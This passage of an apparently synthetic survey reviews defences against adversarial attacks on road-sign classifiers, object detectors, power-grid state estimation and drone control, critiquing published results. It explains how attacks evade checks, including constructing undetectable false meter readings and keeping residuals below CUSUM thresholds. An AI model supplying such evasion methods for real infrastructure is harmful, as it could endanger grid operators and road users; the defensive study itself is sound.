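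The paper also argues that an attacker would have to fool both sensors to cause a mistake, but this conflicts with its own minimum rule. If the root classifies a stop sign as a triangle, the triangle leaf can only output triangular signs, so the answer is wrong whatever the camera shows. The attacker needs to control the camera image too only if they want to choose which triangular sign the leaf outputs.

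The paper's theoretical case for invariants depends on a similar assumption. It considers a task with many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can make them all point to the wrong label. But if the attacker cannot change k of the features, the sign of their average matches y with probability Φ(√k · η). With η = 0.5 and k = 36, this is Φ(3), or 99.9%. A few protected features can therefore be enough, but the calculation assumes that the attacker cannot change them. The point-cloud attacks cast doubt on that assumption for LiDAR scans.

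### Location, voices and learned groups

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested shape and location together. They used the positions recorded in KITTI and data from OpenStreetMap to identify places where a round sign could only be a speed limit. Removing the other round signs raised the certificates of speed-limit signs much more than shape alone did, without reducing accuracy. The trial was small and assumed that the car's position and the map were correct.

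The largest gains came from a different task, identifying speakers by voice. The dataset had about 106,000 three-second recordings of 1,172 people. The root predicted the speaker's gender, and each leaf chose among speakers of that gender. At σ = 0.025, the average radius rose from 0.123 to 0.255 for women and from 0.135 to 0.259 for men. Certified accuracy barely changed, rising from 88.80% to 89.62% for women and falling from 92.67% to 92.65% for men.

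This doubling of the radius is hard to accept at face value. It describes only the leaves, but the root works on the same audio that the attacker alters, so the root's own radius also counts towards the minimum, and the paper does not report it. The new radii are also puzzlingly large, at about ten times σ. Even 100,000 unanimous votes certify only about 4σ, and by Cohen and colleagues' formula, 10σ would take about 10²⁴ votes. The road-sign averages at σ = 0.25 have a milder version of this problem, at about 4.3σ. The gain should also be small, because two voices of the same gender are usually easier to mix up than a man's and a woman's, so the strongest rival should usually stay on the list, as it does for round signs.

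The researchers also tried deriving the groups from data. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, an adversarially trained network mostly confused animals with other animals and vehicles with other vehicles, so they made one leaf for the six animal classes and one for the four vehicle classes. With adversarial training for the root and both leaves, robust accuracy rose from 38.77% to 45.46%, and clean accuracy rose slightly too. The gain is smaller when measured against a published network trained with the same method, which had already reached 44.72% robust accuracy.

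Here the root was a serious weakness, since it chose the right group for only 84.25% of attacked images. On their own, the leaves correctly classified 69.04% of attacked non-living images and 40.78% of attacked living ones, which averages to 52.1% over the whole test set. A root that attacks could not fool would therefore have raised accuracy under attack by more than six points.

It is unclear whether the same approach helped on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Clustering a network's internal activations put 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 in one group and the other digits in a second, and robust accuracy with these groups was 84.72%. The paper gives the ordinary classifier's robust accuracy as 87.13%, which would mean the grouping did harm, but an appendix gives it as 82.35%, which would mean the grouping helped. The digits in each group also have no obvious feature in common, so it is hard to judge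 when the grouping would fail.

A simple hand-written rule did better on the same digits, although the attacks were weaker. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, assumed that each pixel in a scanned digit should be either ink or paper, so their program rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. About nine in ten pixels are already near one of these values, and an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 cannot push them past the 0.5 threshold. Rounding alone raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary network from 0% to 74.64%. The rule's protection depends heavily on the threat model, because an attacker who can change pixels by more than 0.5 can flip any of them.

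### Colour as a check on the answer

Eykholt and colleagues also built a colour rule for road signs. Instead of limiting the labels beforehand, it checks the network's answer afterwards. Let F(x) be the label from an ordinary network, T(x) the sign's dominant colour, and G a table that lists the signs of each colour. The output is

C(x) = F(x) ∩ G(T(x)).

If the colour is red but the network outputs a blue sign, the intersection is empty. This shows that something is wrong but not what the right answer is, so the system can pass the image to a person.

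The auxiliary colour detector needs no training. It finds the sign by looking for strongly coloured pixels, using simple formulas such as R = r − (g + b)/2 for redness. It then assigns each pixel of the sign to red, yellow or blue, whichever is nearest in hue, and takes a weighted vote.

To test it, the researchers attacked the network with changes of up to 8/255, trying to turn 3,021 stop signs into eight blue sign classes and one yellow class. The attack fooled the network on 13,633 images with blue targets, but the detector still output red for 93.53% of them. It also output red for 95.33% of the 2,389 images that fooled the network with the yellow target. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 97.51%.

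These attacks were not designed to fool the detector, so they were not adaptive. In a separate test, the researchers shifted whole colour channels up or down by 8, and the detector's output stayed the same for only about 75% of the stop signs. Most failures were on dark or blurred pictures. An attack that optimised each pixel separately might change the output for more signs, so 75% is best read as an upper limit.

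White signs are a larger gap in the colour check. White has no hue for the detector to measure, so the check accepts any reported colour when the classifier labels a sign as a white one. An attacker can therefore make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a white sign without triggering the check. American speed-limit signs are white, so the check would have missed the stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as Speed Limit 45. A shape check would have caught them, because speed-limit signs are rectangular and stop signs are octagonal.

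### One speed limit read as another

Neither shape nor colour helps when the real sign and the attacker's target share both. German speed-limit signs, for example, differ only in their numbers.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, showed that this kind of attack can work on a production car. They had no access to the car's software, so they designed altered speed-limit signs using their own neural network. They restricted the changes to shades of grey so that the alterations looked like wear or sun damage.

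Most such designs fail on an unfamiliar system, and printing full-size signs is expensive. The researchers therefore showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from different angles, and tested the photographs on a second network. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views. They chose a smaller set of these by eye, printed them, and drove past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert.

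About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. This count includes signs that made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, but excludes signs the car ignored. The 40% applies only to designs that had survived the selection, so a random altered sign would be much less likely to fool the car. This offers little protection, because an attacker can run the same selection.

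A shape-first classifier would have sent all of these signs to the leaf for round signs. The location rule would not have helped either, because it narrows the list to speed limits without choosing among them. Only the leaf's learned robustness could have protected the classifier, and the table above shows that the shape rule adds little to it for round signs.

### What commercial cars do

Car makers do not publish whether their sign readers use shape or colour rules, but later road tests were more reassuring than those of Morgulis and colleagues. Wang and colleagues reproduced three attacks that had an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar networks in the papers that introduced them. On the commercial cars, the rate was 6.67%, and even the one vulnerable model still read speed limits when attacked with the same methods.

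The sign memory that three of the models have may explain part of this gap, since a single second in view was enough to trigger it. Against such a car, Wang and colleagues estimate a hiding attack's chance of success as

P = ∏ᵢ fᵢ^( d / (n·v·t) ),

where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, divided into n segments, and fᵢ is the share of camera frames in segment i in which the attack works. The car moves at speed v and needs a time t to memorise a sign.

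An attack can fail because it works poorly over one range of distances. One set of stickers, designed with full knowledge of the network, worked in 56.8% of frames on average but in only 10% of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres away. Its estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car with memory was 6.6%. Another design had an estimated 45.1% chance of hiding a real sign and an 87.6% chance of making a fake one appear, even though the fake worked in only about a third as many frames.

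The formula also suggests caution about the road tests. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres from the sign, so the car had about 22 seconds to detect it. Suppose an attack works in 90% of frames at every distance and the car memorises a sign in one second. The attack then has about a 9% chance of success at 5 miles per hour, but about 68% at 30 miles per hour. Some attacks that failed on the car park roof might therefore work on a road, at least against the models with memory.

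None of these tests involved making a car read one sign as another, which is the attack that shape rules address. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect of memory on such an attack would depend on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with each new one, which they did not test. If the car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to fool it from far away, when the sign is small in the image. If it replaces each reading, a speed-limit attack has to work at close range, just before the car passes the sign.

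## Logical rules that link several detectors

The digits on a speed-limit sign identify it when its round shape alone cannot. A program that uses both properties needs a way to combine them, and it can also use each to correct errors in the other. A classifier that sorts signs by shape first cannot recover from a misread shape, but a program that weighs several rules together can, because the other rules can outweigh one bad reading. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) built such a program for road signs in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*.

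### How the rules vote

A main classifier names the sign, and each auxiliary detector looks for one property, such as an octagonal border. Two kinds of rule connect them. Under a permissive rule, the property is enough to establish the label, so an octagonal sign must be a stop sign. Under a preventive rule, the label requires the property, so a sign can be a stop sign only if it is octagonal. The octagon supports both rules because no other sign has that shape. The round border of a 50 speed-limit sign supports only a preventive rule, since other signs are round too, and the permissive rule relies on the digits instead.

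The program combines the answers in a factor graph, a set of variables joined by weighted constraints. For a single label, let o be 1 if the program accepts the label and 0 if it does not. Let s* be the main classifier's answer, sᵢ the answers of the detectors in permissive rules, and sⱼ those of the detectors in preventive rules. Then

P(o | s) ∝ exp( b_o + w*·1[o = s*] + Σᵢ wᵢ·1[sᵢ ⇒ o] + Σⱼ wⱼ·1[o ⇒ sⱼ] ),

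where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the w are weights, and b_o is a constant for each value of o. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side false, so each rule penalises just one combination. Comparing o = 1 with o = 0 gives the log-odds of the label:

ln( P(o=1) / P(o=0) ) = b + w*(2s* − 1) + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ).

A permissive detector counts as evidence for the label when it fires, and a preventive detector counts as evidence against the label when it does not fire. Otherwise, they have no effect.

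Suppose the main classifier has a weight of 2, two octagon detectors, one of each kind, have a weight of 2.8 each, and b is 0. Stickers make the main classifier reject a real stop sign, but both octagon detectors fire. The log-odds are −2 + 2.8 = 0.8, so the program still accepts the label, with a probability of 69%. If the stickers also stop both detectors from firing, the log-odds fall to −2 − 2.8 = −4.8, and the probability is below 1%.

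The program learns the weights from data. Let α be the chance that a detector votes when its vote would be correct, and ε the chance that it votes when its vote would be wrong. If the detectors are independent and equally reliable with and without an attack, the best weight is ln( α(1−ε) / (ε(1−α)) ), which is 2.8 for α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2.

The main classifier is almost perfect on clean images, so training on those alone would give it nearly all the weight. To represent attacks, Gürel and colleagues flipped its answer at random in a chosen share of the training examples. They tried eleven values for this share and reported the best results, which came from 0.8 for white-box attacks, 0.4 for stickers and 0.2 for black-box attacks. An operator wouldn't know the best value in advance, but the rules also helped consistently with the share fixed at 0.5.

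### Results on road signs

The full program has 19 models and covers 12 kinds of German sign. GrabCut, a standard image-processing routine, cuts out the sign. Some detectors then receive only its border, and others only the outlines of what is printed on it. For the sticker test, the researchers swapped in American stop signs and digitally pasted the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues onto 40 images.

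| Test | Main classifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on stop signs | Ordinary training | 5% | 87.5% |
| Stickers on stop signs | Trained on attacked patches | 90% | 100% |
| White-box changes up to 8/255 | Ordinary training | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| White-box changes up to 8/255 | Adversarial training | 71.76% | 81.58% |
| Clean images | Ordinary training | 99.38% | 98.28% |
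| Clean images | Adversarial training | 93.72% | 96.79% |

With only 40 images, the rise from 90% to 100% amounts to four signs, but the rise from 5% to 87.5% is too large to be luck. The rules also helped where learned robustness did not carry over to other kinds of change. The patch-trained network resisted stickers well but scored only 28.76% under the small changes to every pixel, and the rules raised this to 67.98%. Changes in contrast reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 31.97%, and the rules raised it to 66.69%.

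At 8/255, the ordinary network with rules and the adversarially trained network without them both score 71.76%, but they faced different attacks. The attacker computed the changes against the whole adversarially trained network, and against only one of the 19 models in the program with rules. The equal scores therefore don't establish that the rules are the better choice, even though they reduce clean accuracy much less than adversarial training does.

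The main weakness of the white-box tests is that they targeted only the main classifier, not the detectors. Gürel and colleagues explain that some steps in the program, such as GrabCut, have no usable gradients, so the standard attack cannot run through the whole program. Attackers can get around this by replacing such a step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* broke several defences this way.

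Instead, the researchers trained a single network to copy the whole program's answers and attacked the copy. At 8/255, the program scored 76.18% on the resulting images. This test is weak because the same images only reduced the unprotected main classifier's accuracy to 60.52%, compared with 43.13% under direct attack. It is still unknown how the program would do against an attacker who targets the detectors. The changes probably harmed the detectors even without targeting them, because accuracy with the rules still fell from 98.28% to 71.76%.

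### A bound that needs independent errors

Gürel and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect rules to help. Suppose there are n permissive and n preventive detectors, all with the same α and ε, and two equally common answers. Half the inputs are under attack, and the main classifier is right on every clean input and wrong on every attacked one. The detectors make their errors independently of one another. The program's accuracy A over all inputs then satisfies

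A ≥ 1 − exp( −2n(α − ε)² ).

With n = 5, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 1 − exp(−3.6), or about 97%, so ten mediocre detectors would make up for a main classifier that fails under every attack.

The proof mistakenly uses n votes instead of 2n. The corrected bound is 1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²), which gives 83% in the example. The true figure is 96.7%, the probability that at least six of the ten detectors are right. The published formula is therefore close in this case, but it can give too high a figure in others. Both bounds approach 100% as n grows.

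The bound is weak for the road-sign program itself, which has only one permissive and one preventive rule for each kind of sign. With n = 1 and the same α and ε, the corrected bound is just 30%.

A more serious problem is the assumption that errors are independent. It is reasonable for accidents such as a smudge on one part of a sign, but an attacker looks for a change that causes many errors at once. Suppose each detector is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of those errors come from a change that fools all the detectors together. In 10% of cases every detector is wrong, and in the remaining 90% each is wrong independently with a probability of one in nine. With ten detectors, the accuracy is 89.8%, compared with 96.7% if all errors were independent. With twenty, the corrected bound is 97%, but the accuracy cannot exceed 90% however many detectors an engineer adds.

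The attacker does not need to fool every detector either. In the sticker example, stopping the two octagon detectors from firing was enough, and both detect the same property from the same pixels.

The road-sign program gives an attacker several ways to cause shared errors. All its detectors use the same camera image and depend on GrabCut to find the sign. If an attacker makes GrabCut cut out the wrong region, every detector receives the wrong pixels. The 17 yes-or-no detectors also share one network design, and attacks often transfer between similar networks. A separate physical channel, such as LiDAR, would come closer to justifying the assumption.

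### Certifying the whole program

A certificate can avoid the assumption by considering the worst case for all the detectors at once. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) first bounded how far an attack can move each detector's output, then bounded how far the final answer can move if every output shifts as far as its bound allows.

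Randomized smoothing limits how far an input change of a given ℓ₂ length can move each detector's smoothed probability, using the same worst-case formula that gives the certified radius.

For example, take a speed-limit sign that an attacker wants to pass off as a stop sign. The main classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.30, and the octagon detector gives "octagon" a probability of 0.10. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 can raise these to at most 0.68 and 0.39. The main classifier alone could therefore give the wrong answer. If the program strictly enforces the rule that a stop sign must be an octagon, the combined probability of a stop sign is

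p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + 1 − p₁ ),

where p₁ is the main classifier's probability and p₂ the octagon detector's. In the worst case this is 0.46, so the program still rejects the label, even if one change fools both models as much as possible. The margin is thin, however. Had the octagon detector started at 0.20, the worst case would be 0.55, and the certificate would fail.

This example has only one rule, so it needs one line of arithmetic. With many rules, the program has to add up the weights of every combination of true and false facts that the rules allow. Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard as computing this sum, for which no efficient general method is known. Their method assumes that a separate procedure can compute the sum exactly, which restricts it to small or conveniently structured sets of rules.

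Yang and colleagues tested this approach on images of primates, using rules about which species belong to which groups. Certified robustness was over 50% when attacks of ℓ₂ length up to 0.5 reached half of the detectors. That scenario suits a system with separate sensors better than one with a single camera, where a change to the picture reaches every detector. They report that the rules still gave an advantage over a single network when the attack reached every detector, which is the more relevant comparison.

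*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) made certification practical for larger sets of rules. It expresses the rules as a Markov logic network, which gives each combination of facts a probability that rises with the total weight of the rules it satisfies. It trains a small neural network to approximate the result, which avoids counting every combination. It applies randomized smoothing to the whole program, so every noisy copy of the image passes through all the detectors and the rules.

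The smoothing theorem holds for any procedure that turns an input into a label, so this certificate does not require independent errors or exact logic. A poor approximation of the rules would lower the program's accuracy but would not invalidate the guarantee.

| Task | Size of change | Best defence without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of animal | ℓ₂ radius 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| 50 five-letter words | ℓ₂ radius 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
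| 12 German road signs | ℓ₂ radius 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 altered features | 53.8% | 54.5% |

The figures are certified accuracies. The gains are largest where the rules contain the most redundancy. Any three letters in their right places usually identify one of the 50 words, so the program can recover a word after losing two letters. The animals have 85 annotated attributes, such as being furry or having a tail. Road signs offer far fewer cross-checks, and there CARE's advantage over the best rival is at most 1.4 points at the radii tested.

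The program of Gürel and colleagues gained far more, 28.6 points at 8/255, with similar rules on the same 12 kinds of sign. That gain was measured under particular attacks, so it isn't directly comparable with a guarantee. Only the guarantee covers attacks on the detectors, and it shows hardly any benefit from the rules. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from not attacking the detectors.

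Zhang and colleagues describe the PDF result as an improvement from 22.6% to 54.5%, but their table includes a network that reached 53.8% without any rules, by learning to predict the properties in the rules alongside the main answer. Nearly all of the gain on this task therefore seems to come from the additional labels. That explanation does not hold for the animal and word tasks, where the same kind of network did no better than the other baselines.

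### What the certificate costs

Certifying the animal classifier took 163 true-or-false facts and 1,590 rules. An exact count could involve up to 2¹⁶³, or about 10⁴⁹, combinations of those facts, so an approximation is needed. Running the detectors also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues describe one main classifier, 85 attribute detectors and 28 detectors for broader groups such as big cats, all built on a standard 50-layer network. If each has its own network, a single noisy copy of an image requires 114 network runs. The certificate uses 10,000 copies per image. A single smoothed network would need 10,000 runs for this, but the full system would need more than a million, too many for a car to complete while approaching a sign.

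Using fewer detectors would take fewer resources but help less. At a radius of 2.0, ordinary smoothing certified 22.8% of the animal images. Adding ten randomly chosen detectors raised this to 29.2%, thirty raised it to 40.8%, and the full set raised it to 61.0%. The best rival method certified 36.0% at this radius, more than the version with ten detectors, although Zhang and colleagues write that ten are enough to beat the rival methods.

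*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the approximation by encoding the rules in probabilistic circuits, which compute exact probabilities in time proportional to the size of the circuit. It returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one, even under attacks of limited size. When many rules overlap, the circuit can become very large, which slows the calculation. The guarantee is also less direct, because a car that receives the set "stop sign or speed limit" still has to decide whether to brake.

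### Objects that belong together

Some checks look at the whole scene instead of a single object. Cars often appear near traffic lights and rarely near boats, so a program can collect such patterns from ordinary photographs and flag any combination that is very unusual. A simple version flags an image if

min over pairs (a, b) of P(a | b) < τ,

where P(a | b) is the share of photographs containing object b that also contain object a, and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 1%. If 20% of photographs with cars contain a traffic light and 0.1% contain a boat, an attack that turns a stop sign into a boat on a busy street triggers the alarm.

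An attacker who knows about the check can make the system detect the stop sign as a traffic light instead. The rule limits which wrong labels will pass, but the attacker needs only one. The rule is also less reliable than the octagon rule on unmodified inputs, because unusual real scenes, such as a car towing a boat, can fail the check. Lowering τ to accept such scenes gives the attacker more labels to choose from.

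Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into an attack called *ADC*. It searches for a single change that both fools the object detector and keeps the scene plausible to the consistency check. On two standard collections of photographs, it typically fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the check more than 80% of the time. If both rates apply to the same attempts, at least 65% of attempts did both. The check had done well against earlier attacks, but those were designed without taking it into account.

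### Two readings of the same picture

A different kind of check compares two programs that should agree about the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, paired an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object, with an instance segmentation network, which traces each object's outline. They count an object as consistent if both networks give it the same label in nearly the same place. If m objects match, and the networks report N_det and N_seg objects, the score for the image is

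C = 2m / ( N_det + N_seg ).

For example, if the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation network reports eight, and six match, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. The program raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

The check makes no assumption about which objects belong together, so an attacker can't evade it just by choosing a plausible wrong object. Both networks have to report the same wrong object in the same place. The check can therefore detect an attack even when both networks are wrong, which would defeat a vote. The best pairs were networks of similar design. An attack on one often damaged both, but it caused different errors in each, and the mismatch revealed the attack.

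Chen and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. On driving scenes, the best pairs reached an AUC of 99.9% against attacks that targeted one of the two networks with changes of up to 16/255.

They did test the check adaptively. Their attack minimises prediction accuracy while rewarding agreement between the networks, using the loss

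L = β·L_con + (1 − β)(L_det + L_seg).

L_con measures how similar the networks' raw object proposals are, L_det and L_seg measure their errors, and β sets the balance between these terms. In one test, the average consistency score was 0.91 on clean images, 0.10 when the attack targeted only the detector, and 0.52 under the adaptive attack, which still left both networks nearly useless. At the strongest setting reported for β, the AUC fell to 95%.

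That loss could matter a great deal on the road. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of clean images would catch about 98% of attacks at an AUC of 99.9%, but only 50% at an AUC of 95%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm every five seconds at the system's speed of 20 frames per second.

The adaptive attack could also be stronger. It rewards agreement between the raw proposals, whereas the check compares the final boxes and labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss could be improved. The accuracy figures in their adaptive test match those of a pair of networks with different designs, not those of one of the pairs that reached 99.9%. Given the findings of Tramèr and colleagues, an adaptive test by a defence's own inventors is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

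An attacker might not need a better loss. The tested attack ruined the readings of almost everything in the picture, but someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can leave the other objects alone. Suppose both networks correctly report the same ten objects before an attack, and the attack then hides one of them, a stop sign, from the detector only. Nine objects still match, so the score is 18/19, or about 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. If the attack hides the sign from both networks, the score is 1.

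Chen and colleagues also printed an altered stop sign and drove a test car towards it. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still detected it and the program logged an alarm. This shows that the check can run in a moving car, although the physical test was not adaptive, because the attack targeted only the detector. The result may also depend on how many other objects were in view. If the stop sign is the only object, hiding it from one network reduces the score to zero, while on a crowded street the same attack could pass unnoticed. Checking each object separately would remove that weakness, but it would also raise an alarm whenever the two networks disagreed about a distant pedestrian or a half-hidden car, even without an attack.

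## Physical laws as a check on sensor readings

A single change to a camera image can mislead every detector that uses it. Separate instruments are harder to fool at the same time, and physical laws often determine how their readings relate. A program can use those laws to predict each sensor's reading and raise an alarm when the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted readings, is too large. An attacker cannot change the laws but can falsify readings and exploit errors in the program's approximate model.

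### Power grids and the residual test

Operators of a power grid cannot measure everything they need to know, so a program estimates the state of the grid from its meters. A common approximation is

z = Hx + e,

where z lists the m meter readings, x lists the n unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and e lists the measurement errors. The matrix H gives the reading that each meter should show for any given state. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The program finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best by least squares, and raises an alarm if ‖z − Hx̂‖, the length of the residual, exceeds a threshold τ.

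Suppose two lines deliver 5 and 3 megawatts to a substation. Each line has a meter and a third meter measures the total, so the readings are 5, 3 and 8. An attacker adds 5 to the first reading, making it 10. The best fit spreads the mismatch evenly over the three meters and estimates flows of 8.33 and 1.33, with a total of 9.67. Each reading is 1.67 away from its estimate, so the residual is √(3 × 1.67²), or about 2.9. If the attacker also adds 5 to the total, the readings are 10, 3 and 13. These fit perfectly, so the residual is zero, and the operator believes that the first line carries twice its real load.

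Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works for any grid described by the equation above. The attacker picks any false change c to the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate then moves by exactly c, and the residual stays the same:

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖.

In the example, c is (5, 0) and Hc is (5, 0, 5). The false readings obey the law because they describe another state that the grid could be in, so lowering the threshold would not help. The extra meters protect the grid because they are difficult to tamper with.

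In the 2011 journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that a hidden attack always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters. In the example, m − n is 1, so any two of the three meters are enough. An attack on a large grid can require far fewer than m − n meters, because each unknown quantity affects only a few meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker who could choose which meters to tamper with usually needed only ten to give one chosen quantity a specific false value. An ordinary computer took about a tenth of a second to find some hidden attack that used at most four meters.

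One remedy is to put some meters out of the attacker's reach. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) studies how to find the smallest set of meters that would protect a chosen part of the state. Ruling out every hidden attack requires protecting at least n meters, because their readings alone must be enough to determine the whole state. That means at least two of the three meters in the example and roughly 300 in the large test grid.

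Because meters have measurement errors, the check must tolerate small discrepancies, which an attacker can exploit. If each meter in the example has a standard error of 0.5 megawatts, a threshold of about 1.3 gives false alarms 1% of the time. An attacker who controls only the first meter can then add 2.2 megawatts and escape detection about half the time. Liu, Ning and Reiter found that attacks exploiting this tolerance could succeed even when a perfectly hidden attack was impossible.

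All these attacks require detailed knowledge of H, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures and is normally available only in control centres. Many meters are also inside guarded substations, and an experienced operator might notice something odd. The equation is a linear approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids. Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge these limits, which make their simulations better evidence about the residual test than about how easily someone could cause a blackout.

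Even when the alarm goes off, the operator may not be able to tell which reading is false. When the attacker changed only the first meter in the example, all three meters had residuals of the same size, and discarding any one would make the other two consistent. If the operator discards the correct total, the false reading of 10 remains. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) describes attacks that deliberately set off the alarm and cause the program to label accurate meters as faulty.

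### Control invariants for drones and rovers

A vehicle's motion follows physical laws, so a program can check whether sensor readings are consistent with them over time. If the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, its position a tenth of a second later should be about one metre further on. This check is useful for sensors that an attacker can influence without breaking into any software. For example, sound at the right frequency can shake the moving parts of a gyroscope, and false satellite signals can give a GPS receiver the wrong position. Encrypting the sensor's output would not help, because the sensor itself produces the false reading.

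Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built such a check from what they call control invariants. These describe how a particular vehicle, under its particular control software, responds to commands:

x′ = Ax + Bu
y = Cx + Du

Here x is the vehicle's current state, x′ its next state, u the commanded target, and y the predicted output, such as the roll angle. The form of the equations is specified by hand from engineering knowledge, while the numbers in A, B, C and D are learned from recorded test missions. For one quadcopter, about five missions were enough for the numbers to settle. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, argue that this combination is better than training a neural network to predict the vehicle's motion. A network may learn dynamics that no real drone has, and its alarms give little indication of what went wrong.

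Choi and colleagues tested 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, using four real vehicles and several simulated ones. The program averaged the squared difference between prediction and reading over a window of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds. It raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per combination and detected every attack in another 20, after 0.2 seconds on average. The check added less than 2.3% to the running time of the control software.

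But the attacks were fairly crude. The researchers simulated them in software, often by replacing readings or motor signals with constant or random values. Their most careful attack shifted a rover's heading by 30 degrees, first in one direction and later in the other. The alarm threshold for one quadcopter was 91, apparently in squared degrees, so a steady error of 9 degrees in the roll angle would not have triggered it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who imitates the vehicle's normal behaviour might escape detection. They consider this difficult because the attacker would also need to know the planned route and the current commands.

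The model also has to match the vehicle. Equations fitted to a quadcopter running one control program gave clearly wrong predictions for the same quadcopter running another. Prediction errors also rose sharply in winds of 30 metres per second, though drones are rarely flown in such conditions. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of faults and attacks in computer-controlled physical systems, points to more ordinary causes of mismatch, such as a new payload, a draining battery or worn parts. In all these cases the coefficients in the program no longer fit the vehicle, even though Newton's laws still hold.

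### Errors too small to trigger an alarm

Choi and colleagues' program sets its accumulated error back to zero at the end of each window, so a weak attack may never build up enough error to trigger the alarm. Quinonez and colleagues use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) instead, which has no fixed window. If r(k) is the residual at reading k, the sum changes by the rule

S(k+1) = max( 0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b ),

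and the program raises an alarm when S exceeds τ. The constant b is the error that the program tolerates at each reading. It has to be larger than the typical residual in normal operation, or S would keep rising without any attack.

Suppose the program checks speed, with b = 0.2 metres per second and τ = 1. An attack that causes a residual of 0.5 raises the sum by 0.3 with each reading, so the sum reaches 1.2 and the alarm sounds after the fourth reading. A residual of 0.2 adds nothing, however long it continues. The most damaging undetected attack raises the sum to τ on the first reading, with a residual of 1.2, and then keeps the residual at 0.2 indefinitely.

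A speed error of 0.2 metres per second becomes a position error of 12 metres after a minute. That may not matter to a ship at sea, but the same speed error could move a car across a 3.5-metre lane in less than 18 seconds. One defence is a more accurate model, which allows a smaller b. Reducing b to 0.05 would cut the drift to 3 metres a minute. Another defence is an occasional position reading that the attacker cannot influence. If one arrived every ten seconds, the original drift could reach only 2 metres before the program detected it.

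Quinonez and colleagues mainly pursued the first of these, replacing the linear equations with the standard nonlinear equations of motion for quadcopters and cars, which predict sharp manoeuvres better. In their examples, the program detected false GPS data on a drone after 0.2 seconds and a false lane position on a small car after 0.1 seconds. They also report that it caught more attacks than Choi and colleagues' method, sooner and with fewer false alarms. A hidden attack could crash a drone protected by the older method, while the new one limited the damage.

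Quinonez and colleagues judged detectors by the worst damage an undetected attack can do, which makes sense because an adaptive attack will stay below the threshold. In *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020) found that detectors based on control models missed their hidden attacks, which could take a vehicle far from its target or make it crash. Pattabiraman (2020) reports that one type, which gradually delayed the vehicle, lengthened drone missions by at least 25% and rover missions by at least 30%. Such small disturbances are hard to tell apart from wind or friction, which the detector has to tolerate.

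Quinonez and colleagues also assume that at least one combination of sensor and motor signals still reveals the attack. If an attacker can falsify all of these signals consistently, the program cannot detect the attack, just as the grid operator cannot detect a false state that fits every meter reading.

### Shadows in a laser scan

LiDAR scans, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues used to read the shapes of road signs, obey a simple geometric law. A solid object stops a laser beam, so the scanner should receive nothing from the space behind the object. Checking scans against this law can expose an attacker who creates false points by sending laser pulses to the sensor. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes how such attacks can make a self-driving car detect a vehicle that is not there.

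The size of the empty region follows from similar triangles. If the scanner is at height H and an object of height h stands at distance d on a flat road, with h less than H, the object hides a stretch of road of length

s = d·h / (H − h).

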